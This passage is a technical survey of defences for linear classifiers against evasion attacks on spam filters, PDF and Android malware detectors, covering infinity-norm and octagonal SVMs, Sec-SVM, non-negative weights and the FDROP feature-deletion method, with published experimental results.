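These methods rested on intuition and experiments, which left open how to define evenness and which attacks call for it. The dual norm settles both questions. An attacker with a 1-norm budget of ε can lower a linear score by at most ε‖w‖∞, so the quantity to limit is the largest absolute weight, and the attack that calls for limiting it is a sparse one. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, applied this result to spam and malware detection. Their infinity-norm SVM replaces the usual ½ w·w with ‖w‖∞ and keeps the hinge loss. It can be written as a linear program:

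minimise over w, b, ξ and t:  t + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to:  yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point i

−t ≤ wⱼ ≤ t for every feature j

The constraints keep ξᵢ at or above the hinge loss of point i, and minimising the objective makes the two equal. Likewise, t becomes equal to the largest absolute weight. *Variable selection for the multicategory SVM via adaptive sup-norm regularization* (2008) uses the same technique in a multiclass classifier. With 200 features and 500 training points, the program has 702 variables and 1,400 constraints, which is small for a standard solver.

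The penalty depends only on the largest absolute weight, t, so every other weight can grow to t or −t without increasing it. A feature that reduces the hinge loss even slightly therefore tends to end up with a weight of t or −t. The ordinary SVM penalizes every weight, so its weaker features keep smaller ones. This problem is a linear program, so it has an optimal solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow. Counting the constraints that meet at such a corner shows that at most M − 2 weights lie strictly between −t and t, where M is the number of training points exactly on the margin. A strong penalty can make all the absolute weights equal.

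The bound ε‖w‖∞ is exact when the attacker can use the whole budget on one feature, for instance by adding many copies of one keyword to a PDF file. A feature that only records whether a word is present can change just once. An attacker who changes K such features lowers the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which may be well below K‖w‖∞. Take the two classifiers of the previous section, with weights (3, 1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), and a message that contains all four words. Removing two words lowers the uneven classifier's score by at most 3 + 1 = 4 points and the even one's by 3, so even weights reduce the worst-case damage by a quarter. The bound K‖w‖∞ falls by half, from 6 to 3. Kolcz and Teo measured evenness with a similar sum, the share of the total absolute weight held by the k largest weights, which suits word features better than the infinity norm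 does.

### Evenness, sparsity and the octagonal penalty

Demontis and colleagues measure evenness by the average absolute weight divided by the largest:

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞)

Here d is the number of features. E is 1 when all absolute weights are equal and 1/d when only one weight is nonzero. For weights (3, 1, 1, 1) it is 6/(4 × 3) = 0.5, and for four weights of 1.5 it is 6/(4 × 1.5) = 1. The SpamAssassin figures come from a different formula, which gives 0.67 and 1 for the same two classifiers, so they are not comparable with these values of E.

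Even weights conflict with sparsity, the share of weights that are exactly zero. A phone or an embedded device may have little memory and power to spare, and a classifier with many zero weights is cheaper to store and run. It is also easier for a person to interpret. Because E counts zero weights in the average, it can never exceed the share of features that the classifier uses. Demontis and colleagues proposed a compromise between the two aims, the octagonal penalty:

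(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1

With two features, the weight vectors with a penalty of 1 form an octagon. The 1-norm part increases with the size of every weight, so a feature that barely reduces the hinge loss gets a weight of zero. The infinity-norm part depends only on the largest weight, so the remaining weights tend to grow towards the same size. At ρ = 0.5, the penalty is 4.5 for the uneven classifier and 3.75 for the even one. Increasing ρ makes the weights more even but sets fewer of them to zero. Training is still a linear program.

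The dual norm also shows that this penalty equals the damage an attacker can do by shifting every feature by up to 1 − ρ and adding a further perturbation with 1-norm at most ρ. This attack combines a dense perturbation with a sparse one.

### Tests on spam, PDF files and digits

Demontis and colleagues compared five SVMs that differed only in the penalty: standard, infinity-norm, 1-norm, octagonal and elastic net. The elastic net mixes the 1-norm with the squared 2-norm. For each task they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples at random, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated the procedure five times.

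The spam data came from a public collection of about 75,000 emails. Each of the 200 features recorded whether a word was present, and the attacker could add or remove words. The PDF data came from about 11,500 files, and its 114 features counted keywords. In these files the attacker could only add keywords, up to the highest count seen in training. The attacker knew the classifier perfectly in both tasks.

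As the number of changes grew, the infinity-norm SVM kept the largest area under the ROC curve up to 10% false positives, on both spam and PDF files. The octagonal SVM came out reasonably secure with fewer features. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, gives the sparsity and evenness of each classifier:

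| Penalty | Spam: zero weights | Spam: E | PDF: zero weights | PDF: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared 2-norm (standard SVM) | 0% | 37% | 0% | 47% |
| Infinity-norm | 4% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| 1-norm | 86% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Elastic net | 67% | 6% | 55% | 13% |
| Octagonal | 12% | 88% | 69% | 29% |

The thesis describes the PDF data as a different collection with 100 selected features, so the PDF columns may not match the published setup exactly. The octagonal SVM behaved as expected from its penalty. On the PDF files it used 31% of the features and had an E of 29%, which means the features it kept had nearly equal absolute weights. On spam it discarded only 12% of the features, so it saved little computation.

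Demontis and colleagues chose C and the mixing constants by maximising the area under the ROC curve plus 0.1 times E (0.2 times E for spam) plus 0.1 times the share of zero weights. This rule rewarded the 1-norm and elastic-net SVMs for discarding features, so they may look more vulnerable than if they had been tuned for accuracy alone.

The training sets were also small, with 500 emails for 200 features. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) found that, against infinity-norm attacks, the matching penalty outperforms the 2-norm when data are scarce and attacks are strong. If the same is true of sparse attacks, training on so few emails would favour the infinity-norm SVM more than training on the full collection would.

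The ranking changes for dense attacks. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, an attacker altered an image of a 9 to make the classifiers read it as an 8. A sparse attack could change the grey levels by 2,000 in total, enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white. Only the infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs still recognised the 9. A dense attack limited to a 2-norm of 250 fooled both of them and the 1-norm SVM, but not the standard and elastic-net SVMs. The demonstration used a single image, but the result agrees with the theory that a 2-norm penalty protects better against 2-norm attacks.

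### Unequal costs for the two kinds of error

Spammers disguise spam, but nobody disguises legitimate mail to look like spam. The attacker in the training problem should therefore have more freedom to change malicious examples than legitimate ones. Katsumata and Takeda had shown that a designer can represent this difference by changing the cost of errors on each training point. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, applied the idea by splitting the constant C in two:

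minimise over w and b:  ‖w‖∞ + C₊ Σ (hinge losses of malicious points) + C₋ Σ (hinge losses of legitimate points)

Russu's team compared this classifier with the infinity-norm SVM that has a single C, and with both versions of the standard SVM. They report using 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 malicious emails for the spam test, split equally between training and testing, and 500 samples of each class for the digit test. They measured the share of malicious inputs detected at a 1% false-positive rate. They chose the constants partly by simulating attacks on held-out training data, which selects for robustness more directly than E does.

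The infinity-norm SVM was much more secure than the standard SVM against sparse attacks on both spam and digits, but much less secure against dense attacks on digits. Unequal costs brought only a slight further improvement. They tend to move the boundary away from the malicious examples, which catches more disguised spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. Keeping false positives at 1% requires moving the boundary most of the way back, so the only remaining benefit comes from any change in the relative sizes of the weights.

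### What the attacker can change, and at what price

The PDF experiment showed a weakness in E. The octagonal SVM was more secure than the standard SVM, even though its E was lower (29% versus 47%). Demontis and colleagues explain that E allows for any change to a feature, while the simulated attacker could only increase keyword counts. Adding a keyword with a positive weight makes a file look more malicious, so only the negative weights helped the attacker. In the extreme case of the two four-feature classifiers, all the weights are positive, so an attacker who can only add words cannot lower either score, yet one classifier has an E of 0.5 and the other an E of 1.

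Demontis and colleagues consider the problem negligible because E still helped them tune the balance between security and sparsity. But a designer who used E to choose between the standard and octagonal SVMs for PDF files would have picked the less secure one. When attackers can only increase features, limiting only the negative weights makes more sense. The linear program would then keep the constraint wⱼ ≥ −t and drop wⱼ ≤ t. The Android malware detector of Demontis and colleagues, covered in the next section, fixes upper and lower limits on the weights in advance.

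Comparing weights also requires features on similar scales. For the same predictions, the weight on a file's size is a thousand times smaller if the size is in bytes rather than kilobytes. The infinity-norm penalty would hardly restrain the smaller weight, and an attacker could still add thousands of bytes. Russu notes that the bound on the score change is useful only if feature values are bounded too, which designers usually ensure by rescaling every feature to a common range.

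Rescaling does not make all features equally easy to change. A spammer can easily misspell a word, but changing the server that sends the mail may be hard. Lowd and Meek modelled this by giving each feature j a difficulty aⱼ per unit of change. If the attacker must keep Σⱼ aⱼ|δⱼ| below a fixed limit, the matching penalty is the largest value of |wⱼ|/aⱼ. This follows from a duality between weighted norms that *New Computational and Statistical Aspects of Regularized Regression* (2019) sets out. The constraints in the linear program become −aⱼt ≤ wⱼ ≤ aⱼt, so a feature that is twice as hard to change can have twice the weight.

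Keeping weights even can make a classifier less robust when some features cost more to change than others. Suppose the first of the four features costs 3 to change and the others cost 1 each. Each unit of budget then lowers the uneven classifier's score by at most 1 and the even classifier's score by at most 1.5. The uneven classifier is now more robust because its large weight is on the feature that is hardest to change.

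### Feature selection

Designers often discard less informative features before or during training to save computation or avoid overfitting, but this can make a sparse attack easier. If a designer drops two of the four features and doubles the weights of the others to 3, an input of four ones still scores 6, but the 1-norm budget needed to bring that score to zero falls from 4 to 2. Earlier experiments by Biggio, Zhang and others also found that attackers needed fewer changes to evade classifiers with fewer features.

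Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, dispute the conclusion that feature selection weakens security. They trained logistic regression with a 1-norm penalty to tell handwritten 7s from 9s and searched for the smallest change to an image that would cause a misclassification. The 1-norm of this change was three times as large for the full 784-pixel model as for a 10-pixel model. They argue that this comparison is unfair because the larger model has more features to change, so they divide the 1-norm by the number of features. By this measure, the smaller models were more robust on the digits, ransomware and PDF malware. Cutting the digit model to 10 pixels also lowered its accuracy by about 4.5%.

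The right measure depends on what limits the attacker. A spammer who has to change three words instead of nine has less work, whatever fraction of the filter's vocabulary those words make up. The relative measure matters if the defender also runs a detector for unusual inputs. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu found that successful attacks on smaller models differed more from genuine inputs, which could make them easier for such a detector to catch.

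For infinity-norm attacks, the relative and absolute sizes of the change are the same, so the case for fewer features is the same under either measure. The smallest successful change was ten times larger for the model with 10 pixels than for the full model. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also links sparse weights to robustness against these attacks in linear classifiers, as the 1-norm penalty would suggest.

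For their spam experiment, Demontis and colleagues reduced the vocabulary to the 200 words that best separated spam from legitimate mail before training any classifier. The infinity-norm SVM could spread its weights only over those words, so the experiment does not show how much more protection it could get from a larger vocabulary.

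## Bounded weights tested on Android malware detection

A much larger test of limiting weights used about 127,000 Android apps and 10,000 features instead of 200 words. The test used Drebin, a malware detector from 2014 that is light enough to run on a phone because it examines an app's manifest and compiled code without running the app. The manifest lists the permissions the app requests, the hardware it uses, its components and the events it responds to. The compiled code shows the system functions the app calls and the network addresses it may contact. Drebin turns each item into a binary feature, which is 1 if the app contains the item and 0 if not. A linear SVM then scores the app and classifies it as malware if the score is zero or more.

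An attacker can usually add features without affecting what the app does, for instance by requesting a permission the app never uses. Removing features is riskier, since the malicious code may need them. Manifest features are especially hard to remove, because an app without a permission it needs stops working properly.

### A limit on every weight

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis and colleagues measure a classifier's sensitivity as the drop in its score per changed feature. Sort the absolute weights from largest to smallest and call them |w₍₁₎|, |w₍₂₎| and so on. If an attacker turns x into x′ by changing K binary features, then

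(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ ‖w‖∞

The middle term is the average of the K largest absolute weights, so the first inequality is the previous section's limit on the total drop, divided by K. For the weights (3, 1, 1, 1), the average is 3 for one change, 2 for two and 1.5 for four. Four equal weights of 1.5 give an average of 1.5 for any number of changes, which is no improvement when the attacker can change all four features. Limiting the largest weight should therefore protect best against attackers who can change only a few features.

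Their secure classifier, Sec-SVM, keeps the ordinary SVM objective and adds a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ for each weight:

lⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every feature j

If every feature's weight must lie between −t and t, the infinity norm of the weights is at most t, so the limits have much the same effect as the infinity-norm penalty. Demontis and colleagues preferred limits to a penalty because limits can differ between features and between positive and negative weights. The training problem remains convex with these limits.

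They solve it with a projected gradient algorithm. At each step, the algorithm draws a small random batch of training apps and estimates the gradient for the weights as w − C Σ yᵢxᵢ, where the sum covers only the apps in the batch with yᵢ f(xᵢ) below 1. It moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, then projects them by resetting any weight that has crossed a limit to that limit. For example, if the upper limit is 0.5 and a step takes a weight to 0.61, the weight becomes 0.5. The algorithm updates the offset b in the same way but without limits, and it stops when the objective barely changes. Because each step uses only a few apps, the method works on large data sets.

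Demontis and colleagues chose the limits by maximising A + λS on held-out training data. A is the detection rate, the share of malware caught, when the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps. S is the average detection rate when a simulated attacker who knows the weights may change at most 1, 2, and so on up to M features. They set λ to 0.01, which strongly favours accuracy without an attack, since a gain of 10 percentage points in S makes up for a loss of only 0.1 points in A. They tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1, using the same pair for every feature.

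### Detection rates in the original experiment

The data consisted of 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues randomly drew 30,000 apps for training and another 30,000 for training the attacker's substitute classifier, then tested on the rest. Drebin extracted more than a million features, and the researchers kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and harmless apps. About 3,000 of these came from the manifest and 7,000 from the code.

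The experiments compared Sec-SVM with Drebin's ordinary SVM and with an ensemble that averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half of the features. Without an attack, the ensemble detected more than 96% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, and the other two did slightly worse. A fourth classifier, a Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, did much worse. Manifest features are hard for an attacker to remove, but they evidently omit too much of the information needed to detect malware.

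Demontis and colleagues next tested the classifiers against DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to protect it from reverse engineering. They applied it in seven ways to about 1,500 malicious apps, mostly from other collections. At a 1% false-positive rate, every classifier still detected at least 90% of the malware after each treatment. Sec-SVM and the ensemble performed about equally well, and the ordinary SVM usually did worse. The test was mild because DexGuard leaves the manifest mostly intact and does not target Drebin's features.

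The classifiers differed much more against an attacker who knew the weights and changed the most influential features first. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although these figures give a ratio of 7.5. The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, about 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM's detection rate also fell more slowly than the ensemble's, and Sec-SVM kept a clear advantage when the attacker knew only a substitute classifier.

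A less informed attacker, who imitated the feature frequencies of harmless apps, needed more changes. But after enough changes, the malicious apps had nearly the same features as harmless ones. No classifier that uses only these features can separate such apps, however it distributes its weights.

The selection rule usually set a higher limit on Sec-SVM's positive weights than on its negative ones. Since the largest weight averaged 0.5, the chosen limits were probably −0.1 and 0.5 in most runs. Adding a feature typical of harmless apps would then lower the score by at most 0.1, while removing a suspicious one could lower it by 0.5. Against Sec-SVM, the simulated attacker therefore tended to remove features, which is harder in practice than adding them.

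But the attacker in this experiment changed only lists of zeros and ones and never had to build a working app. Demontis and colleagues argue that someone who has to change many features may break the malware or leave visible traces. If so, having to make fifteen changes is a much greater obstacle than having to make two, though the experiment did not measure how much harder the fifteen are to make.

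### Attacks on working apps

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) tested that argument in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They wrote a program that adds parts of real harmless apps to a malicious app without changing how it behaves. They trained Drebin's SVM and their own version of Sec-SVM on two thirds of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their Sec-SVM capped the absolute value of both positive and negative weights at 0.25 (or 0.2, according to an appendix).

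Without an attack, the SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). This drop is far larger than the slight loss that Demontis and colleagues reported, though the two experiments set their false-positive rates differently. Training may also explain part of the drop, because Pierazzi and colleagues implemented Sec-SVM as a one-layer neural network, which converged less well than a standard SVM solver.

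They then attacked only the apps that each classifier had detected. Every modified app that the program managed to produce evaded its classifier. The program did not always finish:

| Classifier | Apps completed, aiming just past the boundary | Apps completed, aiming well past it | Completed apps that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 89.5% | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% | 100% |

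Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in the research software they used to edit the apps. Even if every failure counts as a successful defence, the attack defeated Sec-SVM on at least 73% of the malware the classifier had detected.

Evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 feature changes on average, but this did not make the attack much harder, because a single piece of added code can bring many features with it. Sec-SVM limits the effect of each feature, while the attacker's effort depends on the number of pieces added. For example, a piece that adds ten features with weights of −0.5 lowers the score by 5, as much as two features with weights of −2.5. Modified apps that evaded Sec-SVM were only slightly larger and more complex than those that evaded the SVM, and editing an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features,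 as the original experiment did, overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

Their attacker knew the classifier's weights. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, studied attackers who do not. These attackers could submit each app to the detector up to 20 times and learned only whether it passed. To plan their changes, they used a substitute classifier of the same type, trained on different apps. All the attacks drew on the same stock of harmless code, so the results differ only because of how each attack chose what to add. The table gives the share of detected malware that evaded each classifier, averaged over three sets of features:

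| How the attacker chose additions | SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.2% | 54.3% |
| At random, keeping those that lowered the substitute's score | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| By their effect on the substitute's score, as in Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| With a strategy learned by trial and error on the substitute | 99.1% | 98.2% |

Sec-SVM gave real protection against random additions but almost none against the two strongest attacks. In the 2010 spam experiments, evenly spread weights had helped most against the attacker who knew the weights. The results may differ because the attackers faced different limits. In the spam experiments, the limit was on changed words, and a skilled attacker had to change more of them to evade a classifier with evenly spread weights. McFadden and colleagues instead limited the number of submissions, and a skilled attacker could make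 several additions before each one.

### A competition for robust detectors

In 2025 the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network, held a competition for robust Android malware detectors, with Drebin and Sec-SVM as baselines. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the entry that won the main test and reports the other entries' results. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test set held 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and an entry could wrongly flag at most 1% of the harmless ones.

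In the main test, the attacker knew the features, saw each detector's output probabilities, and could change 25, 50 or 100 features. In a separate test, the attacker modified the apps themselves, changing at most 100 features, with no knowledge of the detector. The table gives the share of malware detected in both tests. For comparison, it includes a neural network that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained without any defence and ran through the main test.

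| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 50 changed | 100 changed | Modified apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (SVM) | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary neural network | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% | not tested |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

Limiting the weights clearly helped. Sec-SVM lost 2 percentage points without an attack and came second to DeepTrust in the main test. But it was no more robust than the undefended neural network, and it missed 85% of the malware after 25 changes. Most of the benefit of limiting the weights was gone by 100 changes, as the sensitivity inequality suggests.

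DeepTrust passes each app through up to three stages, using two neural networks that were both trained on altered apps. Its result on modified apps looks almost perfect, but it was not an official entry in that test. The attack used in that test may also have been poorly suited to DeepTrust, since changes made in the main test cut its detection rate to 20%. The best official entry on modified apps, C-PCT, detected 35.8% of them, but it caught only 59.2% of malware even without an attack.

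### Ageing detectors

Detectors also lose accuracy over time without any attack, because both malware and harmless apps change. Demontis and colleagues split their apps at random, so their training data included apps as recent as those in the test set. Pierazzi and colleagues did the same to separate the effect of the attack from that of time.

The competition separately measured how well detectors coped with newer apps, using four rounds of 25,000 apps from 2020 to 2022. It scored each round by F1, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over time, Drebin, the least robust of the three detectors, scored highest at 0.793, followed by DeepTrust at 0.782 and Sec-SVM at 0.771. Limiting the weights therefore made little difference to performance on newer apps.

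Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested detectors over a longer period. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, then retrained it every month with correct labels for the 400 new apps that had its least certain predictions. Over the 30 months to December 2024, Drebin had an average F1 of 30.5 out of 100 and Sec-SVM had 26.9.

These scores are far below those in the competition, but the data were harder. 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year, and a classifier with a fixed list of features ignores new ones. An app also counted as malware if as few as two antivirus scanners flagged it. On the same collection, McFadden and colleagues found that detectors missed 64% of 2022 malware with this threshold, but 47% when it was raised to four.

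Methods designed to counter ageing do not necessarily resist attacks. *TIF* (2025) trains neural networks to rely on patterns that are stable over time, and it raised F1 to 39.6 in Herzog and colleagues' comparison. But an attacker who knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code disguised all the malware the model had detected.

### Weights that cannot be negative

The same attacker also defeated Drebin and Sec-SVM every time, but always failed against a third linear classifier, whose weights could not be negative. In Sec-SVM's notation, this classifier has a lower limit of 0 on every weight and no upper limit. As with the all-positive weights in the previous section, additions can never lower the score, so the classifier is certified against any number of them, whereas Sec-SVM's limits only increase the number an attacker needs.

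Herzog and colleagues also let the attacker modify all the malware from January 2022 onwards, so that disguised apps entered the monthly retraining. The last column gives the resulting F1.

| Linear classifier | F1 without an attack | Detected malware that the attacker disguised | F1 when disguised apps enter retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (SVM) | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9 | 100% | 5.5 |
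| No negative weights | 23.6 | 0% | 23.6 |

Retraining on disguised apps helped Sec-SVM slightly and Drebin not at all. The classifier without negative weights kept its full score under attack, but its score without an attack was the lowest of the three. It can use only an app's suspicious features, not signs that the app is harmless.

Herzog and colleagues reduced this loss in F1 with a neural network, MalSets. It uses a text encoder to turn each feature's name into numbers, so it can also use features that first appear after training. From these it computes 200 values for each feature and keeps the highest of each across the app. It then adds them up with weights that cannot be negative, so adding features to an app can never lower its score. F1 without an attack rises to 38.4. The same design without the restriction on the final weights reached 48.1, but the attacker disguised about 96%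 of the malware that this version detected.

The certificate for both classifiers holds only if the attacker cannot remove features. In the original Drebin experiment, the attacker could also delete code features, which would lower the score of a classifier without negative weights. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove features, but they tested only additions, which they consider the predominant threat in the literature.

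## Training against the deletion of features

Features can also go missing without an attacker, as when a camera pixel fails or spammers drop a topic that has left the news. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives the example of the word "hurricane", which may be a strong sign of spam in the training data but absent from later spam. The paper's method, FDROP, trains an SVM to minimise the loss after an adversary deletes the K most useful features of each training point.

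### The deletion game

Globerson and Roweis treat training as a game between a designer, who chooses the weights, and an adversary, who knows those weights and sets K features of each training point to zero. The adversary may choose different features for each point. The designer looks for the weights that give the lowest loss when the adversary deletes the features that raise the loss most.

For a linear score, the adversary's best move is easy to find. Feature j contributes yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ to yᵢ f(xᵢ), and deleting it removes exactly that amount without affecting the other contributions. The adversary should therefore delete the K features with the largest contributions. If sᵢ is the sum of those contributions, the worst-case hinge loss on point i is

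max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + sᵢ)

For norm-limited attacks, the robust hinge loss has the term ε‖w‖∗ in place of sᵢ. That term is the same for every training point, while sᵢ depends on which features the point has. A large weight on "cheap" adds nothing to sᵢ if the message does not contain the word.

In the earlier example of an input of four ones, deleting the K = 2 most damaging features lowers the score from 6 to 2 for the uneven classifier, with weights (3, 1, 1, 1), but only to 3 for the even one, with four weights of 1.5.

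The same sorting provides an exact certificate. If y f(x) stays positive after subtracting the K largest positive contributions, no deletion of K or fewer features can change the prediction.

Globerson and Roweis describe K as the maximum number of deletions, but their formula requires exactly K. If fewer than K features help to classify a point correctly, the adversary may also have to delete features that hurt the classifier. This rarely matters for text, where the adversary can use the remaining deletions on words that are already absent.

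### From the game to a quadratic program

FDROP keeps the usual SVM regulariser and replaces the hinge loss with its worst-case version. The problem is still convex, as in other adversarial training of linear classifiers, but listing every set of K features that the adversary could delete is impractical. With 57 features and K = 10, there are about 43 billion such sets for each training point. Globerson and Roweis avoid the list in two steps.

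Let λᵢⱼ be 1 if the adversary deletes feature j from point i and 0 otherwise. Then sᵢ is the largest possible value of Σⱼ λᵢⱼ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ when the λᵢⱼ add up to K. The first step is to allow fractional deletions by letting each λᵢⱼ take any value between 0 and 1. This does not change the maximum, because moving part of a deletion from a smaller contribution yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ to a larger one never reduces the damage. Fully deleting the K features with the largest contributions is therefore still optimal.

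The remaining difficulty is that the designer minimises over w while the adversary maximises over λ. Linear programming duality turns the adversary's maximum into a minimum with the same value:

sᵢ = min over zᵢ and eᵢⱼ of K zᵢ + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

subject to:  eᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢ + eᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ for every feature j

Here zᵢ is a threshold counted once for each deletion, and eᵢⱼ accounts for any part of a contribution above it. For any zᵢ, the total is at least the sum of the K largest contributions, and it equals that sum when zᵢ is the Kth largest contribution. For the contributions (3, 1, 1, 1) and K = 2, setting z = 1 gives excesses of (2, 0, 0, 0) and a total of 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, which matches the loss found by sorting. Other values of z give higher totals, such as 6 for z = 0 and 5 for z = 2. For the even classifier, z = 1.5 leaves no excess and the total is 3.

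Both players' problems are now minimisations, so a solver can choose all the variables together:

minimise over w, b, s, z and e:  ½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + sᵢ)

subject to:  sᵢ ≥ K zᵢ + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ for every training point i

eᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢ + eᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ for every point i and feature j

Writing the hinge loss with linear constraints in the usual way makes this a quadratic program. The adversary cannot delete the offset b.

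The program is large because it has an excess eᵢⱼ for every feature of every training point, which makes nd of them for n points and d features. With 500 points and 200 features, that is 100,000 variables, while the infinity-norm SVM needs 702 for the same data. Globerson and Roweis considered the program practical for about a thousand points and a thousand features. A later solver, covered in the next section, is faster and also handles an adversary who rescales features instead of deleting them.

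### Kernels and shared deletions

FDROP's weights are a sum over training points, as in an ordinary SVM, but each point enters with some of its features reduced:

wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ (1 − λᵢⱼ)

The λᵢⱼ are the adversary's deletions, and they can be fractional when contributions tie. For example, on the input of four ones, the adversary facing the uneven classifier could delete the first feature entirely and a third of each of the other three.

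These deletions make kernels hard to use. A kernel replaces the inner products between training points, but in FDROP those products depend on the deletions, and the solver has to choose the deletions during training. With an RBF kernel, the classifier's output is also no longer a sum of separate contributions from each feature, so sorting the features by contribution does not find the worst deletions. Globerson and Roweis left kernels as an open problem.

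They also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every point. This is a better model of a dead pixel or a broken sensor, and it is less pessimistic. The training problem is still convex in w, but finding the worst deletions becomes hard. A set of deletions that greatly affects one point may barely affect another, so the adversary must consider all the points at once. This requires maximising a convex function, which is generally intractable. Trying every set of features works only when there are few sets, but Globerson and Roweis found that K often had to be around ten.

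### Tests with random deletions

Globerson and Roweis first tested FDROP on artificial data with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test points, the SVM's error rose, while the error of FDROP with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

They then used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They chose 12 pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, on which an SVM had an error rate above 5%, and trained on only 50 images of each digit. They deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. FDROP's error rose more slowly than the SVM's as they deleted more pixels.

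The spam experiments used a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features and another of 5,000 emails with 185 features from one researcher's mailbox. Training used 50 emails and testing used 300. On the public collection, FDROP beat the SVM even without deletions, perhaps because an SVM overfits such a small training set. On the private collection, FDROP did better for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both classifiers did about as well as labelling every message legitimate.

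All the digit and spam tests deleted features at random, although FDROP is designed for deliberate deletions. Globerson and Roweis tuned K separately for each number of deletions, using held-out data with the same deletions as the test data. Few designers will know the deletion rate that precisely. The best K was about 25 for telling 4 from 7 with 50 deleted pixels, since random deletions do less damage than chosen ones. K thus served as a tuning parameter rather than an attack budget. The results support using FDROP against random failures when training data are scarce, but they do not measure how well it resists an attacker.

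### Features of unequal value

*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) assigns each feature j a value vⱼ, which can represent how informative the feature is or how much it costs to obtain, like the price of a medical test. The adversary may delete any set of features with a total value of at most N. A journal version with the same title (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) adds proofs, a faster solver and larger experiments.

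Let J be a set of features that the adversary leaves in place, V(J) its total value, and P the total value of all features minus N. The training problem is

minimise over w, b and ξ:  (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to:  yᵢ(b + Σ wⱼxᵢⱼ over j in J) ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ for every point i and every allowed J

ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every point i, and −t ≤ wⱼ ≤ t for every feature j

A point avoids a loss only if it scores at least 1 on the correct side after the largest allowed deletion. The required score is higher when the adversary deletes fewer features. With four features of value 1 and N = 2, the required score is 2 for an untouched input, 1.5 after one deletion and 1 after two.

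This linear program has a constraint for every set of features the adversary could leave, so it has the same size problem as the original deletion game. Dekel and Shamir also solve it by allowing fractional deletions and taking the dual, which reduces the program to roughly nd variables and constraints. The smaller program is exact if every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number. Otherwise, the fractional adversary may delete part of one feature to use up the budget, which can make it slightly stronger than a real adversary. For inputs of size at most 1, this raises the best average loss by at most t.

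### The cap on the weights and the risk bounds

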